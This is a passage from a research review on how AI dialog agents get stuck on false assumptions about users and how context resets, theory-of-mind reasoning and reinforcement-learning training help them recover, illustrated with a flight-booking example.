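The replies in these histories came from the original chatbots. When Huang and colleagues used the models' own replies instead, removing those replies often worked about as well as keeping them.

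These averages are weak evidence about corrections, because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that needed no history. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example". The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving such feedback, as in "The second one is wrong". In the flight example, "I meant after six" is concrete feedback, while a bare "no" belongs in the last group.

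This difference matters when the agent's replies are removed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) repeated part of the comparison and found that removing replies helped with new requests and concrete feedback but hurt when the feedback was vague. This makes sense because a model can't interpret "no" without the offer it rejects. But Huang and colleagues found that the full history was better for both kinds of follow-up in the two models they examined most closely. So it is unclear whether removing replies would generally help even a user who states the correction in full.

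Huang and colleagues also measured how often old replies did visible harm. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations, and it found context pollution in 104 of them (14.3%). At least one reply was affected in 39% of the conversations. They distinguish five types:

- Intent override (39 replies): the model follows a storyline, assumption or task from its earlier reply and misses what the user now asks.
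- Code carryover (30): it reuses faulty code, or code in a language the user no longer wants.
- Factual hallucination carryover (27): it repeats a false fact that it made up earlier.
- Reasoning trace carryover (6): it repeats or exaggerates a rambling pattern of reasoning or a quirk of style.
- Formula carryover (1): it misuses a formula from an earlier reply.

Intent override is the closest of these to a false assumption about the user. It affected about 5% of replies, one of the few such estimates from real users' messages. But the estimate relies on one model's judgment, and researchers checked only some of the cases. It also includes mistakes about tasks and stories, and doesn't show how often users were then unable to correct the model.

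One of the maths examples shows how removing the model's replies can help. The user wanted to know how much John would earn from planks cut from an 80-foot tree, and revealed the facts one at a time. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume, then based each later answer on the previous one and ended up with $97.80. With only the user's messages as input, it ignored the tree's width, divided the usable length into logs and got the right answer, $96.

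To test whether the length of the history caused the problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases of the three main types disappeared. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause the problem, but weaker evidence that removing replies leads to good answers. A model can't carry over an assumption from a random encyclopedia article, so the cases would disappear even if the new answers were bad.

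Removing replies does the most harm when an agent uses tools. *Agentic Context Management* tests this with a simulated telecom support service, where the agent runs diagnostic checks and the results appear only on its side of the history. Three recent models solved 68–79% of the tasks with the full history. When the agent's side was removed, they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps and solved none of the tasks.

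A flight agent could have the same trouble with questions. If the user answers "A" to a question about airlines and that question is later removed, the agent may not know what "A" refers to and may ask again.

### Replacing the conversation with one clear request

Other methods replace the whole conversation with a new statement of what the user wants. *ERGO* (2025) describes a system that monitors the model's uncertainty about the words it generates. When the uncertainty jumps past a set threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single request, and the system resets the conversation. This trigger may miss the most stubborn cases, because an agent can be confident in a false assumption.

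In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu and colleagues add a separate model, called a Mediator, that reads the conversation and writes a complete request in the user's voice for the assistant to answer. Another model prepares rules for the Mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. One rule is to assume that users are not satisfied with the previous solution unless they explicitly approved it, which counters the habit of treating a user's silence as agreement.

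The Mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6 to 73.9, GPT-5.2's from 48.5 to 72.6, and a DeepSeek reasoning model's from 60.8 to 81.9. These gains recovered 55–62% of the points each model lost when instructions came through a conversation instead of all at once. Scores also varied less between runs. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better grasp of what the user means. But the Mediator also has a rule to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies, so part of the benefit may come from discarding those replies. They also present the rules as a way to adapt to an individual's habits of expression, but the rules in their experiment came from conversations with a simulated user, so whether the Mediator could learn a real person's habits remains untested.

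*Agentic Context Management* describes the most elaborate of these systems. Before the agent replies, a separate analyzer model extracts the user's requirements from the user's messages alone, then notes which parts of the agent's earlier work fit them and which don't. The system can add this analysis to the conversation ("Augment"), replace the conversation with the requirements and any work the analyzer judged correct ("Reset"), or have a model restructure the whole conversation ("Rewrite"). Its default, Gated Reset, leaves the opening turns alone and allows at most three resets.

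The paper compares several methods on Laban and Hayashi's tasks with GPT-5-mini, using only conversations that the model usually failed. Each method started from the same failed history and generated a new final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Maths | Python functions | Database queries | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
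| Keep everything and add the analysis | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| *ERGO* | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Remove the agent's replies | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| Gated Reset | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

Each score comes from at most 25 problems, and choosing the hardest conversations tends to exaggerate improvements, since some would have gone better on any second attempt. Tests with three other models also cast doubt on the maths result, because 47% of the analyzer's notes on maths problems already contained the answer, and there was no gain on the rest.

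A fairer test used all 107 database problems and ran each conversation from start to finish. GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% without its old replies and 75.7% with Reset. On 100 programming problems, Reset raised its score from 83% to 92%. So some of the benefit is real, at least when the user's messages contain everything the agent needs.

The analyzer worked well only when it couldn't see the agent's replies while extracting the requirements. When it could see them, the score for the version that adds the analysis fell from 80% to 40% in maths, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% in database queries. Telling the analyzer to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. These results come from single runs on small sets of problems, but the falls are large. A second model that reads the flight agent's offers could adopt "before 18:00" for the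 same reason the agent did.

Liu and colleagues' Mediator takes the agent's replies as input and still helps a great deal, so including them doesn't always ruin a rewrite. The two systems used different models and conversations, so it's hard to say why one worked better.

Faithful summaries also failed. On the same 107 database problems, condensing the history without looking for errors scored 53.3%, slightly below keeping the full history. The summarizing model flagged none of the agent's mistakes in 340 summaries. A summary that accurately records "the agent is looking for flights before 6 p.m." preserves the false assumption. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries did better, perhaps because they left out more. However, a judge compared those replies for quality, and many of the requests did not depend on earlier details.

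Reset keeps little of the agent's work, even though its method is called "context curation." When the researchers checked 66 passages from the agent's replies, Reset had kept only five and had dropped every passage that had measurably helped the agent. They conclude that the improvement comes from rebuilding the request out of the user's messages.

This explains why the system did worse in the telecom test, where the agent needed its old results. Gated Reset scored 58–72%, compared with 68–79% for the full history, though the differences could be due to chance. Adding the analysis without deleting anything made the agents significantly worse. On real conversations, GPT-5-mini strongly preferred the system's replies, but in another check three other judges preferred the replies generated after simply removing the agent's earlier ones.

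These scores measure whether the agent completed a task after earlier turns had gone wrong. None of the experiments gave the agent a false belief about the user and then counted how many useless questions it asked.

### When is it better to start a new chat?

Any user can start a new chat without special software. Laban and Hayashi recommend this when a conversation has gone badly, because the same model may do much better on another attempt with the same facts. They also suggest first asking the agent to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into the new chat. They didn't test this routine with users, but it would give the model the kind of complete list of requirements that worked well in their experiment.

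The agent that writes the summary is the same one that misunderstood the user, so it may repeat its mistake and write that the user wants a cheap flight with airline A before 6 p.m. If the user pastes this into a new chat without reading it, the false assumption becomes part of the user's own message, and removing the agent's replies won't remove it. A user who reads the summary first can see the mistake, which the questions about seats had hidden.

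One of Huang and colleagues' real conversations shows both the appeal of a new chat and this risk. A user was working with GPT-4 on a program that was meant to keep a population of 10 individuals, but the number kept varying. GPT-4's first fix left 2 individuals, its second left 8 and its third left 2 again. It kept rearranging the same formulas without examining the function that caused the problem. The user gave up and asked it for a passage, including the code, to paste into a new chat. There, the model could approach the program afresh, but it would still start with the faulty code.

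A restart can't help much when the error comes from the model's own expectations. In Tran's trivia experiment, asking the original question again in a new chat fixed none of the persistent errors. Similarly, an agent that assumes that people who ask for a Friday flight want to leave during the day will probably make the same assumption when it gets the same request again. Liu and colleagues' argument about the "average user" leads to the same conclusion, since a new chat starts with no more information about this particular user than the old one did.

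A restart also discards everything the agent got right. Morosini and colleagues describe repair as a balance between keeping invalid information and removing valid information, since either mistake can lead to more questions. The flight agent has only one detail wrong, so a full restart makes the user repeat the airline and price to correct the time.

A specific correction, such as "I meant leaving at 6 p.m. or later", is therefore worth trying first, since it takes one message and often works. If the agent accepts the correction and then offers another afternoon flight, starting a new chat will probably work better than complaining again. The user should put the whole request in the first message and state the misunderstood detail in different words.

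Staying in the old chat makes more sense if the agent has looked things up, changed a booking or written something the user still needs, unless the user can copy the results into a new one. If the agent makes the same mistake in the new chat, the old replies were probably not the main cause, so the user should reword the request or add the missing detail before trying again.

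## Does reasoning about the user's mind help?

A new chat removes the flight agent's old offers but gives the agent no better idea of what the user wants. Theory-of-mind methods address this by having the agent write down what it thinks the user believes or wants, rate its confidence in that guess, and predict what the user will say next. If the prediction is wrong, the agent lowers its confidence and considers other explanations.

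Suppose the flight agent assigns a 90% probability to the user wanting to leave before 6 p.m. and 10% to the user wanting a later departure. It estimates that a user who wants to leave before 6 p.m. would still refuse an afternoon flight 30% of the time, because of the price or the airline, and that a user who wants to leave later would always refuse. To update the probabilities after a refusal, Bayes' rule multiplies each one by the matching chance of refusal, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. One refusal gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the earlier departure and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the later one, which rescale to 73% and 27%.

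| Refusals so far | Wants to leave before six | Wants to leave later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |

After two refusals, the agent should think an evening flight more likely, even though the user has given no reason for refusing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each refusal as separate evidence. If the user keeps refusing because every flight is too expensive, the agent's confidence should fall more slowly.

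Two things can block this process. An agent that starts out 100% confident will stay that confident however often the user refuses, because the alternative starts with a probability of zero and multiplication can't raise it. Answers about seats also leave the agent's confidence unchanged, because they fit both explanations equally well.

### Predicting the user's next message

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest version of this method. Its agent tracks the other speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. It keeps three guesses, with confidences that add up to 100%. The agent uses its top guess to write the reply it expects, and another model scores how similar that is to the actual reply, from 0 to 1.

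Yang and colleagues call the next step counterfactual reflection. The agent considers how the two replies differ and whether the truth might be something it hasn't thought of yet. It can then add a guess, raise or lower its confidence in an existing one, or delete one whose confidence has reached zero. Adding guesses is important because if the flight agent's only candidates were a cheap afternoon flight and an expensive one, it could never arrive at the evening flight by shifting confidence between them.

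A language model carries out all these steps by following written prompts. It doesn't calculate with Bayes' rule, so nothing guarantees that its confidence moves by the right amount.

In the experiments, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both the user and the agent. The user had hidden beliefs, desires and intentions, which a model had derived from real conversations about emotional experiences or donating money. A conversation succeeded if the user decided within ten turns that the agent had understood. The table gives the success rates.

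| Agent | Emotional, GPT-3.5 | Emotional, GPT-4 | Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | Persuasion, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no guesses | 41% | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| Uses only its best guess | 39% | 45% | 39% | 49% |
| Revises its guesses, without predictions | 48% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| Revises them after comparing prediction and reply | 53% | 55% | 44% | 55% |

Guessing alone helped little. The full method did best in all four columns, beating an agent that made no guesses by 6 to 12 points, so the benefit seems to come from revising the guess when a prediction fails. But Yang and colleagues drew the hidden mental states from only 100 conversations, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

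The measure of success is also weak because it relies on a simulated speaker to judge whether the agent has understood. When human annotators checked these judgments, their precision ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 with GPT-4 and the full method, so some conversations may have counted as successes when the agent had misunderstood.

These conversations had no deliberately planted false assumptions, so the results show how well an agent comes to understand a user, and only indirectly how well it recovers from a misunderstanding. Comparing predicted replies with actual ones may also give a noisy signal. A user who wants an evening flight could answer an afternoon offer with "no thanks", "what else is there?" or a question about luggage, so an agent that has guessed the preference correctly could easily predict the wrong reply. The method was also expensive, at about two or three dollars per conversation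 with GPT-4.

### Learning which guesses lead to good replies

A guess about the user only helps if it leads to a better reply. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea when training their agent, ToMA, in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep. The model writes two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states and two possible messages for each. A simulation then continues the conversation for up to four turns, and a judge scores how far each speaker achieved their goal. The model trains on the pairs of hypothesis and message that averaged at least 9 out of 10, or on the best pair if none did.

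ToMA was tested on Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations that includes negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. Three small models trained with ToMA scored 0.24 to 0.60 points higher on goals, out of 10, than the same models trained on successful messages alone, and 0.62 to 0.83 points higher in the hardest scenarios. This comparison separates the effect of writing down mental states from the effect of training on successful messages. Even without training, GPT-5 nano's goal score in the hardest scenarios rose from 6.24 to 6.67 when it wrote down mental states before each message.

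Those scores are averages over two speakers that both ran on the same model. But when the smallest ToMA model talked to four other partners in the hard scenarios, its own goal score was higher than the untrained version's with two partners and lower with the other two. Both versions wrote down mental states.

The training also doesn't check whether the hypotheses are true. It keeps the ones that led to good outcomes in a simulation, and a false belief about a friend who wants the blanket could still lead to a friendly compromise. A false belief about a departure time would rarely be harmless, so the same method might select more accurate guesses in a booking task, but Hwang and colleagues did not test one.

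In *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes code while a second infers the user's goals, constraints and preferences, stores them in memory across sessions, and advises the first. On a benchmark that supplied the history of earlier sessions with a simulated user, the pair completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 18.1% for OpenHands, a coding agent without a second agent to advise it. Professional developers who used the system at work for three weeks found it useful 86% of the time.

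This gain is much larger than the others, but it probably comes as much from remembering the user as from reasoning about them, since earlier sessions can contain preferences that the current request leaves out. Lasting memory also carries a risk, because if the second agent stores "prefers afternoon flights", the flight user can no longer get rid of the mistake by starting a new chat.

### When the user is the one who is mistaken

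*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In its introductory example, a Python program stops because it can't find a package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

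The benchmark is useful here because it tests whether a model can infer something the user hasn't said and then act on it. However, the false belief in the Python example is the user's belief about their computer, not an agent's belief about its user.

A language model wrote the cases, using existing material on software, teaching, personal preferences and culture. Another model graded each proposed solution against a checklist. In a sample of 300, its grades agreed with those of human experts 83% of the time.

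Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of using a model. In the separate version, the model inferred the user's belief, inferred the user's background and proposed a solution in three separate calls, so the solution did not draw on either inference. In the guided version, the model made both inferences and used them to write its solution in one reply. The averages below are out of 100 and weight the four subject areas equally.

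| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

With guidance, all six models improved on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, at 13.04 points. The improvement did not extend to every subject. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's score for solutions to preference problems fell from 31.87 to 27.49.

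Longer reasoning alone does not seem to explain why the guided models did better. Ruan and colleagues tested this by asking models to reason step by step without any mention of the user's mind. GPT-5.6 Sol then averaged 25.97, barely more than when it gave a solution directly, compared with 37.45 when it considered the user's beliefs. Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, averaging 20.70 with step-by-step reasoning and 31.21 when it considered the user's beliefs.

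General reasoning therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the instruction to work out what the user believes might act as a hint. Every case contains a user with a mistaken belief, and the instruction may prompt the model to question that belief. In ordinary use, where most requests are sound, it might lead a model to doubt users who are right. A fairer test would also include cases in which the user is correct.

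In the last column of the table, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by another 31 points when it was given ten turns of what the user had done and seen. This evidence helped it more than the instruction to think about the user had. Ruan and colleagues did not run the separate version with this history, so the instruction might add less once the model has the evidence.

They also sampled 100 real conversations with more than eight turns from SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, and had experienced software engineers read them. The user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both in 47 of the conversations. The engineers linked 42 of these flaws to the user's limited view of the project or to the user's preferences and assumptions.

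The agents dealt with few of the flawed instructions well:

- In 22 sessions, the agent followed the instruction literally.
- In 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing.
- In 9, it recognised the problem and acted on it.

The group of 16 is the most relevant to pointless questions. For example, an agent might ask the Python user which version of the package to reinstall, though no answer would fix the error. This question fails for much the same reason as the flight agent's question about seats, but here the false assumption came from the user. The 47% figure may not apply to shorter sessions, which Ruan and colleagues left out.

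### Where theory of mind made little difference

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit. They took four techniques that improve scores on written theory-of-mind tests and adapted them for conversation. One prompt told the model to think ahead and reflect, and another told it to take the user's perspective. The other two techniques trained the model, one on worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

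None of the techniques significantly improved results on tasks with a definite goal. In simulated conversations about maths, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o got 83.2% right without them and 82.6–83.4% with them. Llama's score fell slightly, from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%. The techniques didn't reliably improve coding or document editing either.

In emotional support, by contrast, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score on a benchmark of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, and several other measures improved significantly. Taking the user's perspective helped Llama a little, but reinforcement learning lowered its ethics score on a second benchmark from 5.92 to 5.52.

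Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss a problem that mattered to them, such as academic pressure, over three rounds. In each round, participants blindly ranked replies from different versions of one model. GPT-4o with the prompt to think ahead ranked first 29.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% for plain GPT-4o, but the differences in ranking were not significant for either of the two models tested. The participants discussed only personal problems, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a difference when booking a flight.

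In one example, a user wrote only that they had taken photos at an art gallery. The plain model invited questions, while the modified versions speculated about what the user might want to know. Speculating may feel more attentive, but a possible drawback is that it gives the agent more chances to be wrong.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan and colleagues, possibly because the models differ in age. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, while the strongest models in *BASIS* are from 2026. But even an old, small model can benefit on some tasks. Hwang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and just writing down mental states raised its goal score in social situations from 6.11 to 6.67.

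The nature of the task is a better explanation. A physics problem has the same answer whatever the user believes. The researchers chose the blanket scenario and the Python case so that a good reply would depend on what is in the other person's mind. Booking a flight has a definite goal, like the physics problem, but reaching it depends on knowing what a particular person wants. Theory of mind should therefore help more with booking flights than it did with physics, although none of these studies tested this.

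The techniques also differed. Ruan and colleagues told models to find the belief behind a specific request and use it in the solution, whereas Gong and colleagues adapted more general techniques that others had designed for questions about characters in stories. Testing both on the same tasks would show how much the technique matters. The comparison within Llama-3.1-8B makes the task the most likely cause, but it can't rule out the technique.

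### Inferring a belief and failing to use it

Models can work out what people in stories believe very accurately. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) had models reconstruct what each character could observe, and what the character would then conclude and do. One rule was that characters' beliefs change only in response to what they can see or hear. With this method, Claude Opus averaged 95.94% across five benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 scored 23 points higher than the 72.6% it got by answering directly.

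But a question about a story requires only an answer, whereas a dialog agent has to choose what to do next. *BASIS* shows that a model can identify a user's belief without making full use of it. In the software cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3 for identifying the belief and 24.0 for a solution it wrote separately. The two scores come from different checklists, so the size of the gap means little. The better evidence is that the solution score rose to 39.3 when the model had to use its inference about the belief.

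*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference in 14 models, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and fundraising. In the first task, models read part of a conversation and chose the best description of a speaker's mental state from four options. In the second, they saw a correct description of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, without the conversation, and chose which of four continuations fitted it.

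GPT-5 got 93–95% right in the first task but only 15–17% in the second, where guessing would give 25%. Most other models showed a similar drop. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80–87% in the second task. A professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample right, and a second expert, who was also one of the researchers, got 80%.

Scores below chance suggest that the wrong options were misleading. These options closely resembled the right one, and when Yadav and colleagues replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 62–95%. The models could apparently match a mental state with a broadly suitable conversation, but not choose between several plausible ones. The flight agent faces a similar choice after a refusal, when it could ask about price, offer another airline or check the departure time.

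The test is harder than a real conversation in one respect, because it withholds dialogue that an agent can normally read. The models' accuracy rose steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored more of it. Withholding dialogue was a reasonable attempt to stop models from matching topics without reasoning about the speaker, but it means the low scores don't predict how often agents fail in practice.

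Giving a weaker model, Mistral 24B, Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning with references to the answer letters hidden raised its score on the counselling items from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. This could mean that Mistral could use a mental state once another model had explained how. However, Gemini's reasoning still explained why some options were wrong, which may have made the answer easy to work out.

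An agent that uses inferences about a user's beliefs also has to keep track of when those beliefs change. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind partway through for *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*. For example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models, none of them recent, answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker believed before and after the change.

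On average, the models were right 63.9% of the time about the new belief but only 27.7% of the time about the old one, close to the 25% they would get by guessing. They correctly identified when the belief had changed 67.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias towards recent information.

That is almost the opposite of contextual inertia, perhaps because the belief belonged to someone else. The models read about a character who openly changed their mind, often with a marker such as "Actually" or "I just realized", and the models had no earlier answers of their own to stick to. The result suggests that models usually register clear corrections. But to recover fully, an agent may also need to remember what it used to believe. If the flight agent has already reserved a seat on an afternoon flight, it has to connect that reservation with the old departure time and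 cancel it.

### When the agent's picture of the user is wrong

An incorrect description of the user can be worse than none. Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of users' beliefs and backgrounds before asking for a solution. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions, but descriptions of users from other cases lowered average quality for every model tested.

Results are clearer in a cooperative game where two agents each have a list of friends, with details such as employer and university subject, and have to find the one friend they share. In *BEDA*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a small classifier that estimates what the other player believes, then used its estimates to choose which facts an agent should mention. The classifier was right about 90% of the time in this game. For comparison, they also gave the agents random estimates. The table shows how often the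 pairs found the shared friend.

| Model | No estimates | Random estimates | Classifier's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.7% | 41.1% | 64.1% |

Good estimates raised GPT-4o-mini's score by less than two points, while random ones lowered it by more than 35. Random estimates also sharply lowered the two Qwen models' scores but did not affect GPT-4's, perhaps because GPT-4 relied more on the conversation. An agent designer would need to know how accurate the estimates are and how much the model relies on them.

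Random estimates also made conversations longer with all five models. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 11.7 turns to 16.1, while its success rate fell by more than half. Extra turns with less success nearly fit the definition of a loop, although the agents may not have repeated themselves.

The same paper describes loops in which an agent suggests friends that the pair has already ruled out, without detecting the repetition. These loops occurred when agents had no estimates of each other's beliefs, and Li and colleagues found that adding estimates reduced the problem. This is some of the most direct evidence that modeling the other speaker can reduce repetition. But it comes from examples in a game, so it doesn't show how often the method would help an agent recover from misunderstanding a user.

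Random estimates are an artificial kind of error, but models also make up beliefs on their own. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of six pairs of people searching a building, with one person inside and the other directing them remotely. Models read the transcripts and recorded both people's beliefs and goals after each remark. The researchers compared these records with ones human annotators made with the help of video. In each conversation, OpenAI's o3-mini recorded between 41 and 158 beliefs or goals that the human records neither confirmed nor contradicted.

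Another language model made the comparison, so the counts are approximate. Many of these additions may also have been harmless or even true, but an agent that adds dozens of unsupported beliefs to its notes will probably act on some of them.

Written notes could make a false assumption harder to correct. If the flight agent records "wants to leave before six, 95% confident" and reads this before every reply, the note repeats the misreading in the agent's input. An agent's earlier replies can also distort what it infers, as *Agentic Context Management* found.

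The notes are more useful if the agent shows them to the user, which fits İnan and colleagues' preference for shared understanding over prediction. After the first refusal, the flight agent could say, "I've been looking for flights before six. Is that right?" The agent only has to treat its assumption as uncertain enough to ask about, even if it can't predict the user's answer well.

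## Can training prevent the failure?

A developer can tell an agent to treat its assumptions as guesses, but the agent may not follow the instruction when it matters. Training instead changes the model itself. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to the same conversation, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely, so what the model learns depends on how replies are scored.

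In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to standard training, which scores each reply on its own. A complete answer based on a guess therefore tends to score higher than a short question, even if the user later has to make two corrections. Researchers have instead tried rewarding models for asking before answering, waiting until they have the necessary facts, abandoning earlier answers, and anticipating the user's objections.

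### Asking before answering

CollabLLM scores a reply by what happens after it. For each candidate reply, a second model plays the user and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The method repeats this three times and averages the results. For a reply m, a conversation so far h and a user's goal g, the reward is:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f) | g]

Here f is the simulated future turns, E is the average over them, and R is the score of the whole conversation. R combines how well the result meets the user's goal with another model's rating of how engaging the agent was, minus a penalty for length.

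In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumed that the user also wanted to convert the text to lower case and remove common words such as "the". The simulated user corrected it, but the final program still removed common words. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first, and its program passed every test. The question scored higher than the guess under the reward based on simulated continuations of the conversation, but lower under a reward for immediate helpfulness.

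Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with simulated users. The table compares one version of the trained model with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Model | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Untrained, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
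| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement over the better of the two baselines is 18.5% in relative terms. The gains are 1.8 to 4.0 points, and on a set of 200 maths problems, four points is about eight problems.

The model also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On a set of questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. So some of what it learned was to ask more often, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

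People still preferred CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the version prompted to ask questions.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often models ask questions without such training. More than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked important information, but the seven models tested, from small to frontier, asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases. The researchers also tested models on complete requests from which they had removed details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications became "Help me work on this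 article".

The DialogGRPO training method maps out possible conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. A question earns points for the details it gets from the user and for how well the conversations that follow it tend to end. A question that gets nothing new scores below the average for that point in the conversation, because it wastes a turn. The trained model got missing information from the user on more than 88% of vague requests, without asking too much about complete ones.

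This reward depends on what the user has said, not on what the agent has understood. Once the user supplies a detail, the map treats the agent as having it. If the user says "Not before 6 p.m." and a flight agent records the opposite, the map cannot represent the error. The agent would still earn points for asking about the airline next, because that question brings out a true detail. CollabLLM's reward could catch the mistake, because the simulated user would turn down an afternoon flight, but only if the agent offered one within the next two turns.

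### How many questions are enough?

Trained models can still ask too few questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training made models' questions more useful. It also compared models that had to ask as many questions as there were missing details with models that could stop at any point. With patient simulated users, the models that could stop got answers to 1.9 fewer questions on average, and 4.8 fewer if they had trained with impatient users, so they left some information uncollected. Training with impatient users didn't clearly improve results with impatient users either.

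However, asking more questions is not a reliable remedy. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as models asked more clarifying questions about software tasks, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions. The two findings are compatible if a model's first few questions cover what the user knows and the later ones don't.

*PACT* (2026) found a similar pattern with robots that help people over a long series of tasks. Methods that asked questions frequently gained useful information in some stretches but not in others, and two cautious methods gained little because they asked too rarely. Some trained methods gained the most from early questions and later relied more on what they had learned about the person.

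Asking a good question also doesn't help if the agent mishandles the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the decision to ask from what the model does next. Before training, models failed completely on ambiguous questions. Training on examples largely fixed that, and the main remaining weakness was in how models answered after the user had clarified the question. The flight agent also failed at this stage, when it misread a clear reply.

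### Waiting for the facts

Early answers were associated with poor results in the conversations Laban and Hayashi studied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages early answering because a model can earn points only by attempting an answer. Their method, RLAAR, also gives points for declining to answer when facts are missing.

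In most of the training conversations, the user reveals every piece of a maths or programming problem, and the model earns one point if its last reply is correct. About a tenth of the conversations stop early, and the model then earns the point by writing "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems, then moves to problems in two pieces and works up to five, adding a piece each time the model's average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

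One test problem asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. The untrained model immediately assumed that he wanted ten plants and answered ten. After receiving the last fact, it answered ten again, this time based on a target of 30 tomatoes a week that the user had never mentioned. The trained model abstained until it had been told that Steve eats six tomatoes a day, that his girlfriend eats half as many, and that each vine produces three a week. It then correctly answered 21.

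Li and colleagues divided a model's score when it received a task piece by piece in conversation by its score when it received the same pieces in a list. Training raised this ratio for Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 75.1% on average across four tasks. The list scores changed little, so the ratio rose mainly because the model did better in conversation. The improvement extended to two tasks outside the training data, with database queries rising from 46.1 to 63.2 and tool commands from 48.5 to 52.3. When facts were missing, the model declined to answer 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

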